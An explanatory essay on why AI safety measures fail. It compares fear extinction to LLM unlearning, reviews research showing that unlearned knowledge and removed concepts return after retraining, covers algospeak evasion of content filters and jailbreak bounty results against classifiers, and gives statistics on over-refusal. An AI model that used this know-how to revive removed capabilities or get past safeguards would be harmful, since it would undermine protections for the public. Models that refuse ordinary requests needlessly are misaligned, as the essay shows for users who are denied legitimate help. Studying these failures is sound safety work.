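*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews four ways an extinguished response can return. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a shock until the tone alone frightens it, then hears the tone without shocks until it calms down. The last column of the table gives the nearest counterpart in a language model.

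| Form of return | In the rat | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Fear returns as time passes | None, while the weights stay fixed |
| Renewal | Fear returns when the rat leaves the place where extinction happened | A forgotten answer returns when the question has a different wording or format |
| Reinstatement | Fear returns after the rat receives shocks without the tone | The answer returns after training on other material that doesn't contain it |
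| Rapid reacquisition | The rat relearns to fear the tone faster than it would learn to fear a new one | The model relearns a skill faster than a never-taught model learns it |

Bouton argues that extinction gives the tone a second meaning without erasing the first. The tone becomes like a shout of "Fire!", which people understand differently in a theater and at a shooting range. The second meaning depends more on the surroundings than the first does, as if the animal treated the later lesson as an exception that applies only where it was learned.

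The evidence for this is strong. In one experiment, rats heard a tone paired with a shock only eight times, then heard it 84 times without a shock. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of those 84, but it came back when they returned to the original setting. The effect was weaker in students who were afraid of spiders. About 30% of the distress they lost during a session with a tarantula returned a week later if they met the spider in a different place, compared with 7.5% in the same place.

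*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) concludes from renewal that at least one component of extinction must be inhibition that depends on context. Renewal doesn't rule out that extinction also weakens the original memory somewhat.

An animal that relearns a fear slowly may still have the original memory. After many extinction trials, animals sometimes relearn a fear more slowly than they first learned it, even when other tests show that the old memory has survived.

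### Does the same thing happen in a network?

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic mathematical theory of conditioning, predicts that extinction erases what the animal learned. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction the model's main weakness. In the simplest case, V is how strongly the animal expects a shock, and λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. Each trial changes V by

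ΔV = α(λ − V),

where α is a learning rate. Without shocks, V shrinks to zero and nothing is left. The simplest artificial networks learn by the same rule, so it might seem that networks, unlike rats, really do unlearn.

The prediction changes if the expectation is a sum over several cues. Suppose the tone has a strength of 1, and extinction happens in a new room with a strength of 0. Both cues are present on every trial, so they share the correction equally. The tone ends at 0.5 and the room at −0.5, which add up to zero, so the rat is calm. In any other room, only the tone's 0.5 counts, and half the fear returns.

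If the −0.5 fades with time, fear returns in the extinction room too, which is how *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* accounts for spontaneous recovery. Clarke and colleagues' regression model of hidden triggers uses similar arithmetic to divide a trait between cues.

A language model has billions of weights and responds to a huge number of cues, so training can lower the probability of an answer in many ways that leave most of the knowledge in place. We need experiments to tell whether this happens. Networks also have some advantages over rats, because their weights don't drift overnight and a developer can train against an answer in thousands of settings and keep an exact copy of the original network.

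### How unlearning works

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training text. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the material to forget. But this does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge, so many methods add a second term. Gradient difference, for example, minimizes

−L_forget + α × L_retain,

where L_forget is the loss on the material to forget, L_retain is the loss on material to keep, and α sets how much keeping matters. If α is zero, the method reduces to gradient ascent.

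Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit, and running it for long enough ruins the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) scales its updates down as forgetting proceeds. It multiplies the gradient from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. This multiplier starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning.

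Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It disturbs the activations in some layers when a prompt concerns the forbidden topic, and is meant to leave them unchanged for other prompts. Researchers can also train a model on wrong answers.

These methods make the right answer improbable, or the model's processing useless, on text like the training examples, but none of them finds and deletes the stored knowledge.

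### Telling hidden knowledge from new knowledge

One way to test unlearning is to retrain the model on the forgotten facts and measure how quickly it picks them up. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that such tests lack a reliable baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a model that recovers after a certain number of steps was remembering the facts or learning them anew. Some unlearning methods are also designed to slow down fine-tuning, which could make hidden knowledge look absent.

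Memory researchers have the same problem telling whether a treatment damaged a memory or only inhibited it. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* explains that they try to bring the memory back, for example by changing the setting. An inhibited memory can return, but a damaged one shouldn't.

Deeb and Roger's test brings back some facts by training on others.

1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
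2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts can't teach it the test facts, because the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. If the model now gets the test facts right, it must still have had them after unlearning. The retraining apparently undoes a general tendency not to output facts of that kind, so the test facts come back too.

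Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. The mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights should therefore be zero. High accuracy on the test facts is evidence that the weights still contain information about the answers.

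They tested mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

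Stronger unlearning didn't stop knowledge from coming back. In one series of experiments with RMU, Deeb and Roger let accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain fall to 25%, about chance on four-choice questions. Retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years.

The results were different for facts that the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on random birth years for invented people. After unlearning, RMU again left most of this knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was under 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone would give 25% accuracy, and a model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate under 35% is hard to distinguish from complete removal.

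Unlearning evaluations that use planted facts may therefore make a method look more durable than it would be on pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of planted facts. The animal research suggests another possible reason. Extinguishing a fear in several places is less effective at preventing its return if the animal also learned the fear in several places. Similarly, a fact from pretraining may have appeared in hundreds of different texts.

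Failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. To make recovery harder, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide certain people's birth years while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Another method could still hide facts in a more fine-grained way. The retraining test also can't assess a skill such as programming, because learning one part of the skill helps with the others.

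### Harmless data with a familiar form

Fine-tuning on harmless data can bring forgotten material back, which researchers call benign relearning. An earlier benchmark paper, BLUR, concluded that this depends mainly on the topic of the data. If so, text about Harry Potter should revive forgotten Harry Potter trivia better than text about wizards in general, and meaningless filler should do worst.

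*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so models took more training steps on some than on others. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery sometimes peaked earlier. When the researchers gave every set the same number of steps and measured recovery at its peak, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For the Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the books.

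They then directly tested the effect of sentence form. Their model had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They had it unlearn ten of these authors to see whether it would give the ten authors' full names again after one of two kinds of further training.

- Same authors: other questions about the ten, such as where each was born.
- Same wording: requests for the full names of different authors, phrased like the forgotten questions.

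The same-author examples even included some of the forgotten names, for example in a sentence saying a named author was born in Kuwait City. Yet after 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on these examples did not get the model to answer with any of the names, while a few steps of training on the same-wording examples did.

Yoon and colleagues explain this by measuring which words the unlearning had suppressed. Every forgotten answer began with something like "The full name of the author is," followed by the name. Unlearning had made this shared opening much less likely but had affected the names less. The same-wording examples taught the model to write the opening again, and the forgotten name followed. The pressure to forget had changed what was easiest to change, since suppressing one stock phrase lowers the probability of every answer that uses it.

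The remedy was to write many paraphrases of the questions to be forgotten before unlearning them, so that they no longer shared one form. After 50 steps of this unlearning, training the model on the same-wording examples did not bring back any of the names. The model also forgot faster and lost less of its other knowledge, with an average score of 0.31 on the authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.16 after ordinary unlearning. In rats, extinction in three different places likewise reduces the fear they show in a new place, although it probably doesn't eliminate it.

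The authors were invented, so the model learned about them in fine-tuning, and two of Deeb and Roger's three methods seemed able to remove knowledge learned that way. Paraphrasing may have less effect on facts from pretraining. The evidence that topic doesn't matter is also weaker than the evidence that form does. In the Harry Potter data, all three sets of text were about equally similar to the forgotten questions (between 0.18 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), so similarity can hardly distinguish them.

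If form matters this much, companies that let customers fine-tune their models can't rely on screening the data for forbidden topics. They also can't reasonably reject every dataset that uses an ordinary type of question.

### Erased images

Developers also try to make image generators forget things, such as nudity or a particular object. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took versions of the generator Stable Diffusion that had unlearned a concept by different methods, and trained each a little further on a few images of that concept. Their recovery score is the share of the lost ability that came back. The table shows five of the nine methods. The last column is a standard measure of how far a model's ordinary images are from real ones after it unlearns nudity. Lower is better, and the original model scores 17.

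| Method | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Distance from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% | 72% | 49% | 18 |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 51% | 34 |
| ED | 7% | 52% | 51% | 17% | 233 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 8% | 19 |
| SH | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 129 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, which is easy to reverse, from deeper, long-term forgetting. With ESD, the model seems to keep the visual features but lose the link between them and the word in the prompt. AdvUnlearn uses adversarial training to make the model reject a concept however the prompt is worded, so recovery has to rebuild more. But the researchers sorted the methods partly by how well each one resisted recovery, so the finding that deeper forgetting resists recovery is partly true by definition.

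The table also shows that the same method can unlearn one concept more deeply than another. SalUn resisted recovery well for nudity but badly for parachutes. SH resisted recovery almost completely, but the SH and ED models that had unlearned nudity had also lost much of their general image quality.

Even AdvUnlearn, which produced good images and had low recovery, had not erased nudity completely. Adversarial prompts succeeded against it about 22% of the time before the extra training and 62% afterwards.

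Training on images of a concept might also teach it afresh, and the study had no model that had never seen the concept for comparison. But after training on nude images of only one sex, the models recovered much of their ability to generate nude images of the other, which is some indirect evidence that they had kept some knowledge of the concept.

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones. They altered forgotten images so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. For over 7% of the forgotten images from a standard set of small photographs, the unlearned model recognized altered versions that a retrained model did not. This can happen even when a method carries the ε and δ guarantee described earlier, if the two numbers aren't zero. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the two models must sometimes disagree, but the proof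 assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

### The order of training

Under the retraining standard, an unlearned model should behave like one that was never trained on the forgotten data. But a model's behavior also depends on the order in which it learned things, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They show that "local" unlearning methods, which use only the data to be forgotten, can't meet the standard for every model unless they take the model's training history into account.

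Their proof concerns linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same material. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights beforehand, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀,

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forgotten data and the step size. In a direction where M equals 0.1, the gap grows by 10% per step, so a gap of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. The models' predictions move apart too, and eventually they can't both be close to those of a single retrained model.

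One could reply that each model should be compared with a model retrained in its own order. The two models would then have different targets, and the proof doesn't rule out each reaching its own. Yu and colleagues' experiments with language models mostly avoid this problem. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models in four stages, covering general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then had every model unlearn the refusals. All versions of a model therefore had the same target, which was a model trained on the other three stages in their usual order.

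The versions diverged within a few steps. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest for what the model had learned most recently. In some models, the order also changed the effect of unlearning on mathematical accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

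The order of learning also affected how deeply the model forgot. In a small case study, a Llama model learned two differently worded unsafe answers and a refusal for each of 40 prompts, then unlearned one of the unsafe wordings. In four of the six possible orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both unsafe wordings did.

History can't fully explain shallow forgetting. The proof doesn't cover methods that also train on material the model should retain, such as gradient difference and RMU, yet Deeb and Roger found that pretrained knowledge came back after both.

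### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general reason why later training wears off. It argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to go back to the behavior they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further.

The argument treats a language model as a compression program. If a model gives the next word a probability p, a computer can store that word in about −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset best.

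Suppose a model's pretraining data is k times as large as its alignment data, and the model is then trained further on a small third dataset. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model's fit to the alignment data changes roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. With 10 trillion words of pretraining data and 1 billion of alignment data, k is 10,000. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same pull.

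The theorem describes a model that compresses all three datasets together, but a real model usually learns them one after another, and fine-tuning may include none of the pretraining data. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as the theory's main limitation. They also have not tested elasticity from the start of a model's training to the end.

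Their first experiment saved copies of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. The later copies had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which the researchers interpret as resistance to alignment. Some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two losses also come from different sets of answers, and one set may simply be easier to predict.

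The second experiment is closer to a test of entrenchment. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more good training behaved better at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues call this rebound and found it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

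Rebound doesn't follow easily from the theorem, because more alignment data makes k smaller, which should make alignment sturdier. Rebound also conflicts with He and colleagues' results, in which even ordinary corrective fine-tuning left a model harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved.

### Has unlearning made knowledge stronger?

Rebound would count as entrenchment if, after the same bad training, models that had first received good training ended up worse than models that had received none. Ji and colleagues mainly compare models given more good training with models given less. If the result holds up, the extra good examples did harm once the bad training began, but that doesn't show the developer would have done better to use none. The comparison also concerns behavior such as tone and safety, not knowledge.

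None of the unlearning studies described here reports entrenchment of knowledge. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is well suited to detecting it because it compares the unlearned model with the original after both get the same retraining. A rate above 100% would mean that the unlearned model ended up with more knowledge than the original, but they describe accuracy as returning close to its original level. In Polowczyk and colleagues' study, the highest of the 30 recovery scores was 92%. Lee and colleagues' suppressed model relearned its skill faster than a never-taught model learned it, but this shows only that something of the skill remained.

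These tests could miss a modest strengthening. A model that already gives the right answer nearly every time can't improve much, whatever has happened to its weights. A more sensitive test would be to make a model unlearn a fact, restore the fact, and make the model unlearn it again, to see whether unlearning takes more steps the second time. When Pavlov did the equivalent with dogs, each new extinction of the same reflex took fewer repetitions than the last, until in some dogs a single sound without food was enough.

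## How people adapt to refusals and content rules

A refusal or a word filter can fail through adaptation, when the people who run into it learn what gets past. Nothing inside the system has to change, whereas unlearned knowledge comes back through a change inside the model. Adaptation also differs from a model behaving differently by context, because the system treats the same input the same way throughout and only the input changes. The people also stay where they are, unlike members of a banned forum.

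A developer can measure how people adapt to a language model's refusals by keeping a frozen copy of the model and testing it each month with the newest attempts to get past those refusals. If more attempts succeed over time, the attackers have improved, because the copy hasn't changed. Adaptation is harder to measure on a social platform, where the rules and the users usually change together.

A filter also changes what observers see, even if nobody adapts. Suppose people try to post a banned phrase 1,000 times, 900 times in plain words and 100 times in disguise. The filter stops 99% of the plain attempts and 20% of the disguised ones, so 9 plain posts and 80 disguised posts get through. Disguised posts made up a tenth of the attempts but make up about nine-tenths of what readers see. Nobody changed how they wrote, but a reader might conclude that the ban had led people to disguise the phrase.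 Adaptation adds to this effect when some of the people behind the 911 blocked posts try again with a new spelling.

### Misspelled tags on Instagram

In 2012, after news articles about online communities that promote eating disorders, Instagram announced restrictions on their content. It blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied the aftermath in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014.

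Instagram users respelled the 17 restricted terms in an average of about 40 ways each. Posts with the new spellings drew 15% to 30% more participation and support, such as likes and comments. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), a press release about the study, these posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the larger community.

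The full title of the press release adds that banning words "makes it worse." Such an effect would be entrenchment, but the findings could also come from sorting. Suppose 1,000 people post equally often under a tag. A hundred of them mention self-harm in 30% of their posts, and the other 900 in 5%, for an average of 7.5%. After the restriction, 60 of the first group and 90 of the second learn a new spelling, and the rest stop using the tag. Self-harm now appears in 15% of the posts under the variant, twice the earlier rate, though nobody mentions it more often than before. The total number of self-harm posts under the tag and its variant has fallen by 70%.

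The restriction may still have done some harm. The researchers point out that a search brought up many similar, unrestricted tags, which gave people more to look at than the original tag had. Someone who follows the committed members to a new spelling will also see more posts from those members and fewer from everyone else.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) tracked variant spellings of restricted words in more than two million Instagram posts. Over time, the variants became more common and less like the original words, mainly because newcomers adopted the most extreme ones. This is some evidence against the idea that the restriction hardened existing members. Posts with stranger spellings also got more likes, so the spellings may have become a sign of membership that people would keep using even without the rule.

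To tell whether the restriction changed users' behavior or only sorted them into different tags, researchers would have to follow the same accounts from before the restriction, count their posts under every tag, and compare those accounts with users of similar tags that Instagram didn't restrict. The news coverage also complicates the question, because many people learned from it that these communities existed.

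Chancellor's team suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to support organizations before the results, and offering recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to invent new spellings.

### What a code costs its users

Researchers now call this vocabulary algospeak. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives examples such as "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. Many people who use it are not doing anything the platform wants to prevent. Someone mourning a friend's suicide and someone encouraging suicide have the same reason to write "unalive" if they think a filter will hide posts that use the plain word.

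*Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who respond to banned terms by changing the spelling, and who also communicate through images and sounds, which text filters miss. Some of these communities use pictures of deer and fawns to romanticize frailty. A platform can ban a misspelling with little effect on other users, but it couldn't ban deer pictures without removing many harmless posts. The symbols' meanings also change quickly, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

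Coded language that helps a message evade a filter also tends to make it harder for readers to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this on English-language COVID-19 misinformation, using seven language models and a dataset of 700 examples with five levels of coding. Heavier coding made the messages harder to detect but also harder to understand, and S-shaped curves described part of both effects.

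Suppose someone wants to get a message through a content filter to a reader. The message succeeds if it passes the filter and the reader understands it.

| Coding | Filter catches | Reader understands | Succeeds | Better filter catches | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100% | 5% | 99% | 1% |
| Light | 80% | 95% | 19% | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 16% |
| Heavy | 20% | 45% | 36% | 55% | 20% |
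| Very heavy | 5% | 15% | 14% | 40% | 9% |

With the first filter, medium coding works best and 40% of messages succeed. When the platform improves its filter, heavy coding works best, but only 20% of messages succeed. Observers might still think the filter is failing, because they would see the spellings get stranger.

The study used language models in place of human readers, so it is uncertain how well this describes real communities. People can learn a code, which raises the share who understand it. The trade-off also matters most to people who want a large audience, as spreaders of misinformation usually do. A small community that only wants to reach its own members loses little when outsiders don't understand.

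### How long experts need to get past a refusal

Jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals, follow a similar cycle. Users find them, developers train against or block the ones they learn about, and users look for others. The jailbreaks that work at a given time are therefore mostly ones the developer hasn't dealt with yet, so defenses may be improving even if users keep finding new ones. The amount of work it takes to find a new jailbreak is a better measure of progress.

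The British government's AI Security Institute measures this by having its experts attack models before or after release. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in an area instead of only one. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the older system and over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, from the newer one.

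Part of that increase arose because the institute's experts could use a publicly known jailbreak on the older system but had to invent one for the newer system. That is still progress, because most people who want to misuse a model can't invent a jailbreak, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. However, the two systems may have come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't strictly show one model line improving.

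The experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but protection depended heavily on where companies had put their effort. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's attack team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, so more capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

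The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Hacking is a different area from biology, so this doesn't mean progress had stopped. In February, the AI Security Institute had announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such automation could make hours of expert labor a less useful measure.

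FAR.AI, a research organization, instead estimates what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions in July. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. An attacker who can choose between models only has to break the least protected one that is capable enough for the purpose.

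### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best-defended systems combine refusal training with other safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that read a user's requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none of them got it to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

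Many of the participants adapted to the scoring instead. They toned down their questions to the point of being nearly harmless, or got very long answers that earned points because of their length.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% produced a sufficiently harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training lowered this to 14%, and the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training would have made a much larger difference on plain requests, because the participants had written these prompts to get past safeguards, and many no longer asked for anything very dangerous.

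*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four later versions with eight questions each. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
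| Judges requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| Judges each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | None in the program | 0.036% |
| Final version, whose first check reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final version had been as weak as the oldest, testers would on average have found between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The 100-hour figure is one person's result. The 1,736 hours spent on the final version are the total for all testers, so they can't be compared with the 27 or the 100. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but outside experts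 did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

As with algospeak, getting past the filter has a drawback. Cunningham and colleagues tested the model on hard science questions using two attacks of a kind that had worked on the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other, where guessing would give about 25%. An attacker may therefore get an answer too poor to use. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that people who keep looking could find ones that reduce accuracy less.

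Discovery times don't account for what happens after a jailbreak is found. If an expert spends 100 hours on a jailbreak and posts it, the next person needs only minutes, so protection also depends on how fast the developer responds. In 2026, a technique for bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique and gives little indication of how long it would take to find another.

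Getting past a refusal also doesn't always yield anything dangerous. After a researcher reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that its most important safeguards are separate from the model's own refusals. It said the researcher's examples either contained only public information or hadn't come from Fable 5. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outside testers should also distinguish between getting past a refusal and getting dangerous output.

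### Harmless requests that models refuse

The system that withstood 4,720 hours of attacks also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version focused on chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.38% with the 0.05% of their final version. But in their own measurements, the older type of system refused 0.073% of ordinary requests, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final version refuses slightly more than the two before it.

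Even at these rates, most of the people a classifier blocks are probably harmless, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those and blocks 0.05% of all requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 500, and nine or ten of those are dangerous. The other 490 come disproportionately from people whose work is close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that needless refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for requests overall.

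Biologists had a similar problem with Fable 5, which passes suspicious biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. If Anthropic now draws the line in the right place, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still won't help with dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, which has both harmless and dangerous applications.

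For dual-use work, better classifiers may not be enough. A security professional testing a client's network does much the same things as a criminal breaking into it. Anthropic says the two differ only in who is doing the work and with what authority. It expects Fable 5 to block such work until the company can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It is harder to fake proof of identity than to claim in a prompt to be a professional.

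With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completion, which changed how the model handles requests whose intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained either to comply or to refuse has to guess the user's intent. Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, so the model might explain the general principle and leave out the details that would help a bomb-maker.

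*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that training focused on refusals is brittle when a user's intent is obscure. If a model decides by what the user seems to want, a malicious user can adapt just by sounding innocent. Safe-completion training instead limits the content of the answer, whatever reason the user gives. OpenAI reports that this method improved both safety and helpfulness. The model still has to limit how much detail it gives, and users can try to get past that limit too.

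### Do refusals create the demand for jailbreaks?

Refusals cause jailbreaks in one sense, since nobody needs a trick to get an answer that a model gives freely. It is less clear whether refusals make more people want the forbidden answers, or whether those people would have asked for them anyway.

Refusals would have to increase demand a great deal to leave more people with dangerous answers than if there were no refusals. Without refusals, everyone who asks gets an answer. If refusals multiply the number of people who try by m, and a share s of them succeed, more people get the answer only if m × s is greater than 1. If 5% succeed, refusals would have to make more than 20 times as many people try. If each person makes 20 independent attempts with a 5% chance each, 64% eventually succeed, and demand would have to grow by only about 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who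 fails tends to repeat variations on the same idea, so the true threshold is probably between the two. The threshold is much lower for a banned tag that nearly anyone can misspell. If 80% of users learn the new spelling, a rise of just over a quarter would be enough.

Expert tests can't measure how large m is, because the institute's staff and Anthropic's bounty hunters attack models for pay. Some unpaid users surely enjoy the challenge and are drawn by the refusal itself, but they may have no use for the answer once they get it.

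Needless refusals are a more plausible way for safety training to lead people to adapt. A nurse who can't get an answer about a drug overdose may look up a workaround, and she or the people she shares it with could later use it for something else. This would be the gateway effect that Hobbs and Roberts found when China blocked Instagram.

A developer could use its own records to test whether refusals lead people to try jailbreaks. A classifier scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, even though requests just below it are nearly the same. If people whose harmless requests scored just above the threshold were more likely to try jailbreaks in the following weeks than people whose harmless requests scored just below it, the refusals would be the likely cause. If both groups tried them equally often, the demand for jailbreaks probably existed already.

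The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology safeguards offers another test. People no longer need a trick for questions the model now answers, so the useful comparison is between attempts to get round the safeguards before and after the update on requests it still blocks, such as those in virology. If needless refusals had been teaching people tricks that they then used on forbidden subjects, these attempts should have fallen after the update, relative to attempts in cybersecurity over the same months. If people had wanted the blocked answers all along, the update should have made little difference.

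## Removing the source of a behavior

A jailbreak gets a dangerous answer only if the model can produce one. If a model never learned how to make a virus more infectious, a user who talks it out of refusing gets nothing useful. Developers have therefore looked for ways to change what produces a behavior, such as the training data, the weights that store what the model learned, or the rewards it was trained on.

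### Leaving it out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from some of the training sets. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. For most of the training text, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the final phase, they also tried a milder version, in which a small classifier read the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

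The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about topics close to the dangerous ones, such as the genetics of viruses. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answer choices. Their scores in unrelated subjects didn't fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of these threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics.

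O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to get. The documents and test questions in their experiments came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That difficulty wouldn't hold back an attacker who already has the documents.

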